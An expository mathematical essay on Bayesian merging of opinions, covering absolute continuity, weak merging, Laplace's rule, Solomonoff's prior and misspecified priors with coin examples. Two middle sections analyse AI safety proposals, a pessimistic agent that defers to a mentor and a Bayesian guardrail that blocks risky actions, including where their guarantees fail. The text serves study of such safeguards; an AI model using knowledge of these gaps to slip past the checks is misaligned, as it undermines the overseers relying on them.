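In the proof, the learner and the informed forecaster bet one dollar whenever their guesses differ. The learner considers each bet fair or favourable. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a random walk strays from its starting point, and it implies that the learner assigns probability one to its losses after m bets never exceeding some constant times √(m log log m). By absolute continuity, this limit on losses also holds with probability one under P. One of the two guesses wrong in every bet, so m is at most E_Q(t) + E_P(t), and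 the bound follows by algebra.

The same step explains why nobody can know C in advance. The learner is certain that some finite C exists, and absolute continuity preserves certainties but not lesser degrees of confidence. The learner may be 99 per cent sure that C is below 3 when the true probability of that is one in a thousand.

For example, suppose that under P the tosses begin with a run of heads, the run ends with a tail, and the coin is fair from then on. The run has at least n heads with probability 1/log₂(n+2). The learner is certain that the coin is fair throughout, and guesses tails when it considers both outcomes equally probable. The run ends with P-probability 1 and the two distributions agree from then on, so P ≪ Q. But there is a one-in-twenty chance that the run lasts for a million tosses. The learner would then guess wrong a million times in a row, while the informed forecaster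 would make no errors, and C would have to exceed 600.

### Why there is no rate of convergence

That example also shows that absolute continuity does not imply any particular speed of merging. After a million tosses there is a 5 per cent chance that the learner's forecast is wrong by almost one half, and after a trillion tosses the chance is still 2.5 per cent. Replacing the logarithm with a function that grows more slowly would make the wait longer, and there is no slowest such function. The theorem guarantees merging on almost every sequence but gives no number of tosses after which a user could rely on the forecasts.

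The betting proof shows what is missing. Suppose the disagreements all exceed 0.1, so that no payment exceeds 20 dollars. By Chebyshev's inequality, the learner assigns a probability of at most 400/K to the event that K bets take place and leave the opponent ahead. Under P, the opponent is almost certain to be ahead after K bets if K is large. So if an event that the learner considers this improbable is also improbable under P, then K bets are unlikely to take place.

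How large K must be depends on how small an event's Q-probability must be to ensure that its P-probability is also small. Under dominance, the P-probability is at most a fixed multiple of the Q-probability, so the argument gives a definite number of disagreements. Absolute continuity ensures only that some Q-probability is small enough, so K is finite but could be arbitrarily large.

### What merging means for an agent

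For an agent, P is the distribution over histories that its policy and the true environment produce, and Q is the distribution that its policy and its beliefs about the environment produce. If P ≪ Q, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies.

Leike infers that if the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent's error in estimating the future reward of its own policy is at most the total variation distance. The error therefore tends to zero with probability 1.

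The result applies only to the policy the agent follows, so it does not help the agent that always tosses the red coin and never learns about the blue one. Having that agent toss the blue coin occasionally would solve the problem, but only where doing so is safe.

Irreversible actions are a harder case. Suppose an agent has to pull one of two levers on its first move. One lever yields a prize in every later round and the other yields nothing ever again, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. It gives each possibility a weight of 1/2, so the truth has a large prior weight and the total expected divergence is at most 0.69 nats. After the first pull, all its forecasts are perfect, but if it pulled the wrong lever, it will never win a prize.

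Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that traps of this kind rule out general bounds on an agent's regret. Without further assumptions, no learning rule can ensure that an agent does nearly as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that avoids untested actions and can ask a mentor, such as a human, to act in its place. The agent has a countable list of world-models with positive prior weights. At each step, it takes models in descending order of current weight until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor could do much better according to models drawn at random from its beliefs, or if every policy has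 a worst-case expected reward of zero.

They prove that in the long run the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They also prove a safety result. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, such as a catastrophe that the designers never thought of. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

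(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c compares this with the weight of a second model, which matches the truth until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

The proof needs a lower bound on the weight of the truth. By Bayes' rule, this weight after a history x is w·P(x)/Q(x), so its inverse is the likelihood ratio Q/P from the previous section, divided by w. A non-negative martingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth never drops below δ·w. The second model makes the same predictions as the truth until E happens, so its weight stays at c times that of the truth. If β is close enough to 1, the agent still considers the second model, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or asks the mentor.

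The proof therefore requires more than P ≪ Q. The true environment must be on the list with positive weight, and so must the model that adds a penalty for E. If w is zero, the bound divides by zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Even if w is positive, the bound may require a β very close to 1. If w and c are both 1/1000, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while at first, after which the weight of the truth may be quite large. This helps if the truth starts with a small weight, but not if it starts with a weight of zero. They also consider the assumption innocuous if the list contains every world-model whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, though nobody could run an agent that uses that list. Even that list can leave out an environment that contains another agent of the same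 kind, as the case of two AIXIs shows.

### A guardrail that checks each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check on an AI system's actions rather than a new kind of agent. Before each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The true probability of harm depends on the true theory of the world, which is unknown, so the paper seeks an upper bound on that probability using theories that are cautious but still plausible.

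Bengio and colleagues also assume a countable list of theories that contains the true one with positive prior weight. In the simplest case, successive observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories on the list are identical. The weight of the true theory then tends to 1. From some time onwards, the theory with the highest product of current weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The proof does not specify that time, and they note that a convergence rate would require further assumptions about the theories and the prior.

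If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior may never settle on one theory. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the prior gives equal weight to only two theories, in which the probability of heads is 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The logarithm of the odds between them follows an unbiased random walk, so the posterior probability of each theory comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses, the odds typically favour one theory enormously, although both are equally wrong.

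When observations may depend on one another, the weight of the truth need not tend to 1, because two theories may differ only in what they predict for the first observation. Bengio and colleagues then use the same lower limit on that weight, δ·w, as Cohen and Hutter. Their guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all theories ranked at or above it. If α is less than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action. With w = 1/1000 and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 1/20,000, so a theory with very little weight can block an action.

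Their paper uses absolute continuity differently, requiring each theory to be absolutely continuous with respect to a fixed reference measure so that it has a probability density. Bengio and colleagues treat this condition on infinite sequences as equivalent to the same condition on all finite histories. The coin with bias 0.6 is a counterexample, because it is absolutely continuous with respect to a fair coin on every finite history but not on infinite sequences. The mistake doesn't affect the results, because the proofs use only the densities of finite histories.

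Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally weighted theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold counted as harm and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so harm was rare and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and harm often ended episodes early. Middling values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions of harm, but with these weights the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1024. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous action, whose true probability of harm was one half. The simulation always drew the true theory from the guardrail's list, so the results don't show how a guardrail would perform if its list omitted the truth.

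## The unknown biased coin: good prediction without absolute continuity

In most of the earlier examples where absolute continuity failed, the learner was wrongly certain that a coin was fair. Absolute continuity can also fail when the learner rules out no bias. One example is the Laplace learner from the first section, which spreads its credence evenly over all biases between 0 and 1, when the true coin has bias 1/3.

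Let F be the event that the share of heads tends to exactly 1/3. P(F) = 1, while every coin with another bias gives F probability 0. The learner averages over all biases, and a uniform prior gives no weight to any single bias, so Q(F) = 0. P and Q are therefore mutually singular, so P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q. *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2013) points out that the learner will continue to give the true long-run frequency probability zero. Strong merging fails because the total variation distance stays at 1.

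The forecasts are still good. Laplace's rule, (h+1)/(N+2), tends to 1/3 with P-probability 1 because the share of heads h/N does. After 3,000 tosses with 1,000 heads, it gives 0.3334, and the learner is about 95 per cent sure that the long-run share lies within 0.017 of 1/3. With more data, the learner will become surer of even narrower ranges, though it will always assign probability zero to the exact value.

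The remaining disagreement also affects finite events if they reach far enough ahead. After those 3,000 tosses, the true probability of more than 1,050 heads in the next 3,000 is about 2.5 per cent. The learner's forecast is more than 8 per cent, because there is still slight uncertainty about the bias and a small error in the bias adds up over 3,000 tosses. This uncertainty makes almost no difference to forecasts of the next 30 tosses. More data would correct the forecast for any fixed number of future tosses, but not for as many future tosses as the learner has already seen.

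### No prior merges strongly with every coin

Ryabko gives a short proof that no Q merges strongly with every coin, so the problem is not specific to the uniform prior.

For each bias r, let F_r be the event that the share of heads tends to r. These events do not overlap, so fewer than k of them can have Q-probability above 1/k, or their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Every positive probability is above 1/k for some whole number k, so going through k = 2, 3, 4 and so on lists every F_r with positive Q-probability. Q(F_r) is therefore 0 for all but countably many of the uncountably many biases. Whenever Q(F_r) = 0, strong merging with the coin of bias r fails, just as it did for the bias 1/3.

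The proof doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at Q, so it covers every forecasting method, Bayesian or not. Strong merging can succeed for at most countably many biases, and a countable set has length zero, so if someone picked the coin's bias uniformly at random, strong merging would fail with probability 1.

### A lump of prior weight on 1/3

A learner can still merge strongly with one particular coin if it gives that coin's bias positive prior probability. Suppose it puts weight 1/2 on a bias of exactly 1/3 and spreads the other half evenly over all possible biases. Then Q(x) is at least P(x)/2 for every beginning x, so Q dominates P. The learner therefore merges strongly with this coin, and its regret against a forecaster who knows the bias never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The learner's probability for F starts at 1/2 and tends to 1.

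That convergence is slow, because coins with nearly the same bias fit the data nearly as well. If exactly a third of N tosses land heads, the bias 1/3 has a likelihood about 0.85 × √N times that of the uniform mixture. After 3,000 tosses this factor is 46, which raises the weight on 1/3 from 50 to 98 per cent. If the learner had started with a weight of 1/1000, the weight would have reached only about 4 per cent, and it would typically take about 1.4 million tosses to pass one half.

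If the true bias is something else, the lump adds at most 0.69 nats to the learner's total log loss. This follows from the bound in the first section, which applies to any component of a mixture, because the uniform mixture is itself a component with weight 1/2. But the lump doesn't help the learner merge strongly with a coin of bias 0.34. Even if the learner added a lump at every rational bias, by the countability proof it would still not merge strongly for almost all irrational biases.

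### At most ln(n+1) nats behind any coin

Without a lump, log(1/w) is infinite and gives no bound. A direct count does better. The first section showed that the uniform mixture gives a sequence x of n tosses with h heads the probability

Q(x) = 1 / [(n+1) · C(n,h)].

A coin with any fixed bias r gives all C(n,h) orders of the heads and tails the same probability. Their total cannot exceed 1, so each has probability at most 1/C(n,h). Dividing one by the other,

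Q(x) ≥ P_r(x)/(n+1).

This is dominance with a factor that shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any fixed coin by at most ln(n+1) for every sequence, however it was generated.

For n = 1,000 the bound is ln 1001, or 6.91 nats, about 0.007 nats per toss. A learner certain that the coin is fair would lose about 57 nats over 1,000 tosses of a coin with bias 1/3. After a million tosses the bound has doubled to 13.8 nats, while that learner's loss has grown to about 57,000 nats.

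The regret is that large only when every toss lands the same way, the worst case from the first section. When the true bias is 1/3, the expected regret is about 2.8 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.2 after a million. It grows like half the logarithm of n, so the average regret per toss tends to zero and weak dominance holds.

### Weak and almost weak merging

Kalai and Lehrer introduced weak merging, which suits a learner of this sort. Q merges weakly with P if, for every fixed d, the learner's probabilities for all events determined by the next d tosses converge to the true ones with P-probability 1. Checking d = 1 is enough, because convergence for the next toss implies convergence for any fixed number of tosses.

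They also found a sufficient condition for weak merging. It uses the ratio of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome of each toss to that outcome's true probability. If this ratio tends to 1 with P-probability 1, Q merges weakly with P. For Laplace's rule and a coin of bias 1/3, the ratio is the forecast of heads divided by 1/3 when the coin lands heads, and the forecast of tails divided by 2/3 when it lands tails. Both tend to 1 by the law of large numbers. The same argument applies to every other bias so, as Leike notes, Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin, although no learner can merge strongly with all of them.

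Weak dominance, which requires the average regret per toss to vanish, does not guarantee weak merging. Leike gives a counterexample. Let the true coin always land heads, and let the learner forecast heads with certainty except on certain rare tosses, on which it forecasts one half. If those are tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there are 20 of them in the first million, and each adds ln 2 nats of regret. The total is 13.9 nats, almost exactly the maximum regret of Laplace's rule over a million tosses. These errors of one half are rare enough to keep total regret small, but they never stop, so the learner does not merge weakly with the truth.

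In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky defined almost weak merging to allow for such lapses. It requires the gap between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities, averaged over all tosses so far, to tend to zero with P-probability 1. Equivalently, for any given margin, the share of tosses on which the forecast is off by more than that margin must tend to zero. Weak dominance is sufficient for almost weak merging. It is also necessary if the learner never rules out anything that can happen and, on almost every sequence, its probability for the actual outcome does not become arbitrarily small relative to the true probability.

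They also showed that a belief merges almost weakly with the truth if it is "diffused around" it. This means roughly that the learner gives weight to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, though not necessarily to the truth itself.

### How narrowly Laplace's rule misses absolute continuity

Kakutani's criterion for independent tosses depended on whether the squared deviations had a finite sum. Huttegger and colleagues use a generalisation by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev that allows any dependence between tosses. If the learner forecasts heads with probability q when the true probability is p, the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts is

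(√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))².

If P and Q give every finite beginning positive probability, then P ≪ Q holds exactly when the sum of these squared distances over all tosses is finite with P-probability 1. For a coin of bias 1/3 and forecasts near 1/3, each squared distance is about 1.1 times the squared forecast error, so P ≪ Q holds exactly when the squared errors have a finite sum with P-probability 1.

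After t tosses, the error of Laplace's rule is typically about 0.47/√t, so its square is about 0.22/t. The sum of these squares grows without limit, though only logarithmically, so absolute continuity fails. It would have held if the errors had shrunk like 1/t^0.51, because the sum of their squares would then be finite.

When the prior puts a lump of weight 1/2 on the bias 1/3, the learner's forecast is a weighted average of 1/3 and the Laplace forecast. The weight on the Laplace forecast and the error of that forecast both fall roughly like 1/√t, so the error of the average falls roughly like 1/t. The squared errors therefore have a finite sum.

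*The speed of rational learning* (*International Journal of Game Theory*, 1999) gives a general result about these rates. Absolute continuity implies that forecasts converge at the rate 1/√t, except on a set of tosses whose share tends to zero. Convergence at the rate 1/t implies absolute continuity. For rates between these two, the rate alone does not always determine whether absolute continuity holds.

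### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

Statisticians usually ask instead whether the posterior distribution over the bias concentrates on the true bias. If it does, they call the prior consistent at that bias. Doob proved that a Bayesian's posterior converges to the true parameter for almost every parameter under the prior, provided that the infinite sequence of observations determines the parameter.

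For coins, the argument starts by supposing that the bias is drawn from the learner's own prior and that a coin with that bias is tossed forever. With probability 1, the limiting share of heads equals the bias, so any statement about the bias, such as "the bias is below 0.4", is also a statement about the sequence. By martingale convergence, the learner's probability for the statement tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, with probability 1 over the joint draw of the bias and the tosses. An event with joint probability 1 must have probability 1 under almost every bias with respect to the prior, so the learner's probability converges in this way for almost every such bias.

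Doob's theorem covers almost every bias under the learner's prior, which can still leave out many biases. The theorem applies even to a learner who is certain that the coin is fair, but then every other bias is an exception. Under a uniform prior the exceptions have total length zero, but the theorem alone does not rule out that 1/3 is one of them. For coins, the law of large numbers settles the question for each bias. Richer classes of processes often have no natural set of parameters on which to put a prior, and Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, remarks that a result holding with prior probability 1 can then be hard to interpret.

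Consistency can also hold without improving any forecast. Al-Najjar and Shmaya take an example from Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky in which the "parameter" is the entire infinite sequence of tosses and the prior over sequences is that of a fair coin. As tosses arrive, the learner discards every sequence that disagrees with them, and its posterior converges to the true sequence. But its forecast for the next toss is always one half, while someone who knew the true sequence would predict every toss perfectly.

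### Weight near the truth

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem, which covers independent draws from a single distribution, replaces "almost every parameter" with a condition on the particular truth. For any δ > 0, the Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth is the set of hypotheses whose expected regret per draw is below δ. If the prior gives positive weight to every such neighbourhood, the posterior concentrates around the truth.

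The same condition limits regret, by an argument that works for any prior over coins. Let w be the prior weight of the neighbourhood. The learner's mixture is at least w times the average of the hypotheses inside it, which costs at most ln(1/w) nats. That average in turn has an expected regret of at most δ per toss, because averaging hypotheses never gives a higher expected regret than the average of their separate regrets. After n tosses,

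expected regret ≤ nδ + ln(1/w).

Dividing by n and letting n grow leaves δ, which can be as small as we like, so the average expected regret tends to zero.

Suppose the prior is uniform and the coin has bias 1/3. The biases within 0.015 of the truth have a total prior weight of 0.03, which adds 3.5 nats to the bound on the loss. Predicting with any one of them adds at most about 0.5 nats over 1,000 tosses. The total of 4.0 nats improves on the 6.9 from the direct count. Putting the same weight on a single bias in that range would give the same bound, even if that bias were not exactly 1/3. This is why, as Ryabko notes, a prior that gives weight only to rational biases has the same asymptotic predictive properties as the uniform one. It predicts a coin of irrational bias well even though it gives the true bias no weight.

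### Coins of incomputable bias

Solomonoff's prior is a mixture like the prior over rational biases, but it includes every distribution whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. A bias is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired precision. There are only countably many programs, so almost every bias is incomputable.

By the countability proof, Solomonoff's prior gives the event F_r probability zero for all but countably many biases r, and it does not merge strongly with those coins. (Leike states that this probability is zero for every incomputable bias, but there are exceptions. A program that keeps refining an approximation can print a sequence whose share of heads tends to an incomputable number.)

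Prediction still succeeds because, as Leike explains, Solomonoff's prior dominates every coin with a rational bias, and there are rational biases arbitrarily close to r. This is enough for weak dominance and hence for almost weak merging. Approximating r adds little loss. Ten binary digits specify a bias to within 0.001, and if the bias is near 1/3, an error that small adds about 2 nats of expected log loss over a million tosses. The prior weight of a program containing those ten digits adds a further loss, but that amount is fixed. More tosses justify more digits, with one more digit each time the number of tosses quadruples.

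### Which sequences merge

All these theorems hold "with P-probability 1" and do not identify the sequences on which merging fails. Huttegger and colleagues identify them for computable distributions, using algorithmic randomness. In a Martin-Löf test for P, a program lists, for each k, finite beginnings of sequences with a total P-probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it starts with one of the beginnings listed for that k. It is Martin-Löf random for P if it passes every such test. Schnorr randomness uses only tests for which a program can also compute the total probabilities.

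Their main theorem concerns computable learners Q whose expected regret against P stays bounded over all time. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for P exactly when, for every such learner, the one-step Kullback-Leibler divergences along the sequence have a finite sum. Schnorr randomness has the same characterisation, but with only those learners whose smallest bound on expected regret is also computable.

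Swapping the two distributions in the earlier example of the altered fair coin gives an example of failure. P is now the fair coin, and the learner forecasts heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail. Its expected regret over all time is only about 0.12 nats. But if every toss lands heads, the learner never corrects its forecast, and the divergence of 0.06 nats per toss adds up without limit. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires a sequence that is random for the fair coin, and an endless run of heads is not.

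Their theorem does not cover a uniform prior over the bias of a fixed coin, because the Laplace learner's expected regret is unbounded. The corresponding question for Solomonoff's prior is partly open. The prior's next-toss forecasts converge with P-probability 1 for every computable P, but not on every Martin-Löf random sequence, and nobody has yet characterised the sequences on which they converge.

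### Which guarantees need absolute continuity

The example of the Laplace learner facing a coin of bias 1/3 shows which guarantees depend on absolute continuity. The table assumes that the learner gives positive probability to every finite initial sequence of outcomes.

| Guarantee | Condition | Uniform prior, bias 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all future events converge | Absolute continuity, necessary and sufficient | Fails |
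| Total regret stays finite | Absolute continuity, necessary and sufficient | Fails, growing like half of ln n |
| Forecasts of the next few tosses converge | The actual outcome's forecast probability over its true probability tends to 1, sufficient | Holds |
| Forecasts converge except on a vanishing share of tosses | Weak dominance, sufficient | Holds |
| Average regret per toss tends to zero | Weak dominance, necessary and sufficient | Holds |
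| The posterior concentrates on the true bias | Weight on every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood, sufficient | Holds |

The weaker guarantees that still hold are enough for many decisions. Al-Najjar and Shmaya consider someone who chooses an action before each toss and receives a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcome. If the person's beliefs merge almost weakly with the truth, then over a long enough horizon, acting on those beliefs earns an average payoff within any chosen margin of the best possible. The required horizon depends on the margin but not on the decision problem. Noguchi (2015) reports that weak merging is also enough for players to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. He adds that later work on learning in games has mainly focused on weak merging.

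In a game, however, a player's moves affect what the others do. Like the agent that never tosses the blue coin, a player whose forecasts merge weakly with the actual course of play may still be wrong about how opponents would respond to moves it never makes.

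## Misspecified priors: what goes wrong and which guarantees survive

A uniform prior over biases works for a coin of bias 1/3 because it gives weight to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. A misspecified prior may give no weight to anything near the truth, with consequences ranging from forecasts that never improve to near-certainty about a false hypothesis.

### Forecasts that miss the pattern

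A learner that is certain the coin is fair has the mildest problem. It never learns anything, but its loss is at most 1 bit per toss.

Laplace's rule learns only the share of heads. Suppose the tosses alternate, starting with heads. After an even number of tosses, the rule forecasts heads with probability one half. After an odd number, heads are one ahead, so the rule gives heads a probability slightly above one half, and the next toss lands tails. A learner who always guesses the more probable outcome is wrong on every second toss and has to break a tie on the others. The rule's total log loss over 1,000 tosses is log₂[1001 · C(1000,500)], or about 1,005 bits, which is 5 bits more than the loss of a learner who forecasts one half every time.

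By then the Laplace learner is 95 per cent sure that the bias lies within 0.031 of one half, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model fits. A learner with a slightly richer class of hypotheses would have found the pattern. If it applied Laplace's rule separately to tosses after a head and tosses after a tail, it would lose only about 19 bits over the same 1,000 tosses.

### Blocks of doubling length

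Suppose the sequence consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each block twice as long as the one before. The first ten blocks contain 341 heads and 682 tails. Laplace's rule then gives tails a probability of 683/1025, about two thirds, but the next 1,024 tosses all land heads.

The same thing happens at the end of every long block. If the block has length m, the blocks with the same outcome have lengths m, m/4, m/16 and so on, which add up to about 4m/3. All the blocks so far contain about 2m tosses, so about two thirds of the tosses have the outcome that will be absent from the next block.

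The next block has length L = 2m, about the same as the number of tosses so far. At its start, the old outcome leads by about L/3. The learner keeps guessing the old outcome until the new one catches up, so it is wrong on the first third of the block and right on the rest. By the end of each block, it has been wrong on about a third of all tosses. Over the first ten blocks, it makes exactly 341 errors in 1,023 tosses, not counting ten ties. The error rate is higher partway through a block, reaching about half of all guesses so far when heads and tails draw level. Someone who always guessed that the last outcome would repeat would make only one error per block.

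The result is similar under log loss. The learner loses 944 bits over the first 1,023 tosses, slightly less than 1 bit per toss, but 425 bits over the next 341, about 1.25 bits per toss. Ignoring the data and forecasting one half on each of those 341 tosses would have lost only 1 bit per toss.

### Near-certainty about a false hypothesis

The last failure already appeared in the example of a guardrail whose two theories were both wrong about a fair coin. Here the coin is again fair, and the learner has just two hypotheses, bias 1/3 and bias 2/3, with equal weights. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. The logarithm of the odds is therefore

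(heads − tails) × ln 2,

which is an unbiased random walk. After N tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √N, and a lead of seven is enough to make the learner more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis. This happens in about 48 per cent of runs after 100 tosses, 82 per cent after 1,000 and 94 per cent after 10,000. By that time the lead exceeds 67 in half of all runs, which gives odds of more than 10²⁰ to one in favour of a hypothesis that is false.

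Before the first toss, the learner forecasts one half, the average of 1/3 and 2/3, which is exactly right. The data then drive the forecast towards 1/3 or 2/3. Over 10,000 tosses, the learner loses about 810 bits more than someone who always forecasts one half, which the learner could have done by never updating.

As before, the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability changes infinitely often, but the gaps between changes can be very long. For example, there is an even chance that the numbers of heads and tails are never equal between toss 5,000 and toss 10,000.

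### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the general result behind this example. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, this set contains the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

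The law of large numbers is enough to prove this for a finite list of hypotheses. Let D_A and D_B be the per-toss divergences for hypotheses A and B. Each toss changes the log-odds of A against B by an amount whose mean is D_B − D_A, so after N tosses the log-odds are close to N(D_B − D_A). If B is further from the truth, its weight falls exponentially. For example, if the coin is fair and A and B give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, the divergences are 0.020 and 0.087 nats. After 1,000 tosses, the log-odds in favour of A average 67 nats, with a standard deviation of 20.

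If several hypotheses tie for nearest, the posterior need not converge to any distribution over them, as Berk showed with an example. For richer classes, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) later proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior concentrates near the points of the prior's support closest to the truth, and gave conditions that determine how fast. These results don't cover the doubling blocks, which are not independent draws from a single distribution.

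Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties produce the same behaviour for a while. *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) splits the log-odds between two models after N observations into three parts. The first comes from fitting the models' parameters and stays bounded. The second is random and grows like √N. The third is N times the difference between the models' divergences from the true distribution. The third part eventually dominates, but if the difference is small, the second can be larger for a long time. Suppose the coin has bias 0.51 and the hypotheses are still 1/3 and 2/3, so that 2/3 is slightly nearer. After 1,000 tosses, the learner is more than 99 per cent sure of the worse hypothesis in about one run in five. After 10,000, this still happens in about one run in fifty.

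### What the probability of a model means

A learner can forecast well and still have arbitrary opinions about which model is right. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, considers a learner who gives probability 1/2 to a coin being biased towards heads and 1/2 to it being biased towards tails, and spreads its credence evenly over the biases within each half. Together, the halves form a uniform prior, so the learner forecasts by Laplace's rule. If the coin is fair, its forecasts tend to one half.

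Autzen reports a 2007 result by the biologist Ziheng Yang that, as the number of tosses of a fair coin grows, the learner's probability for a bias towards heads becomes equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, rather than tending to one half. In about one long run in ten, the learner is therefore more than 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. After many tosses, the posterior over the bias is approximately normal, centred on the observed share of heads. The probability of a bias towards heads depends on how many standard deviations that centre lies above one half, and for a fair coin this number is approximately a standard normal draw. More tosses narrow the posterior, but they bring its centre closer to one half at the same rate.

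Autzen proves that if both hypotheses exclude the biases near one half, the posterior probability of a heads bias tends to 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. He argues that a good method should become indifferent between two equally wrong models, or at least should rarely give either a probability above 0.9. This criticism is strongest for the second version, where the forecasts are also worse. In the first version, none of the available answers is correct, and anyone who looks at the posterior over the bias can see it concentrating around one half.

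Biologists had long noticed that Bayesian analyses of molecular data give suspiciously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, attribute this to the method supporting one model with high confidence and rejecting the others when all of them are nearly equally wrong.

*likelihood ratio model selection* argues that averaging the models' forecasts largely avoids the problem, because it does not matter which of several nearly equivalent models gets the weight. That is true if the models make nearly the same forecasts, but equally good models can forecast differently. Heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are equally far from a fair coin but give opposite forecasts, so it matters which one gets the weight, and Bayesian averaging soon puts almost all of it on one of them.

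Checking each model against the data would catch this failure. A coin of bias 2/3 should produce about 6,667 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 47, and a fair coin typically produces about 5,000. The learner's preferred hypothesis is therefore off by about 35 standard deviations. In the alternating sequence, checking the share of heads would find nothing wrong, but counting the changes between heads and tails would reveal the pattern. Such checks can reject a whole class of hypotheses, which Bayes' rule cannot do. However, they depend on someone choosing a revealing statistic, and they do not supply a better class.

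### The bound that holds on every sequence

One guarantee survives all four failures. For every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most ln(1/wᵢ), because the inequality from the first section does not involve the true distribution.

*Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) pairs this bound, which shows that the mixture does almost as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight, with one showing that it does no better. The probability the mixture assigns to a sequence is a weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses assign, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The mixture's loss is therefore never below that of the best hypothesis.

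This guarantee can hold even when the learner misses the pattern in the data, because it compares the learner only with fixed-bias forecasters, which miss it too. In the doubling blocks, the best fixed bias after 1,023 tosses is 1/3, with a loss of 939 bits. The Laplace learner has lost 944 bits, which is 5 more and within the 10 extra bits that its bound allows.

The same guarantee becomes valuable when the prior includes a better hypothesis. Suppose the learner puts a weight of 1/1000 on a source that repeats its previous outcome with probability 0.99. This hypothesis is also false, since the blocks have fixed lengths, but it loses only about 75 bits over the first ten blocks. The mixture therefore loses at most about 85 bits, less than a tenth of its loss without this hypothesis.

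Consider a learner whose only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, when the coin is actually fair. The learner is never more than 1 bit behind the better hypothesis, but both hypotheses fall further behind the truth by about 0.085 bits per toss on average.

### Why the bound does not carry over to other losses

The hypothesis with the lowest log loss may not be the best one for the task. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the two hypotheses put that probability at 0.45 and 0.95, and the learner only has to guess each outcome. The hypothesis 0.45 is much closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, at 0.045 nats against 0.556, because 0.95 incurs a heavy log loss on every tail. The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.45, and the learner guesses tails and is wrong 60 per cent of the time. If it had followed 0.95, it would have guessed heads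 and been wrong only 40 per cent of the time.

This conflict disappears when the true distribution is among the hypotheses, because the nearest hypothesis is then the truth itself, and the guesses that are optimal under it are the best available. Under misspecification, the hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss may do worse than another hypothesis on other measures of success.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure of this kind in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other variables. Their learner averaged over models with different numbers of variables, all of which assumed the same amount of noise in every data point. The actual noise varied, because each point had an even chance of coming from a noisy distribution or lying exactly at zero, with no noise. The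 points at zero lie on the true regression line, so they do not change which line predicts best. But as the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables.

The log-loss bound still applied. A mixture of many regressions can have low log loss even if the individual regressions predict poorly, just as averaging 1/3 and 2/3 gives the correct probability of heads for a fair coin although both hypotheses are wrong. But the bound does not guarantee low squared error or show which variables matter.

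### Tempered posteriors

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy was to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate. The usual rule has η = 1, and a smaller positive η gives a tempered posterior, in which each observation counts for less. Their method, Safe Bayes, uses the data to choose η.

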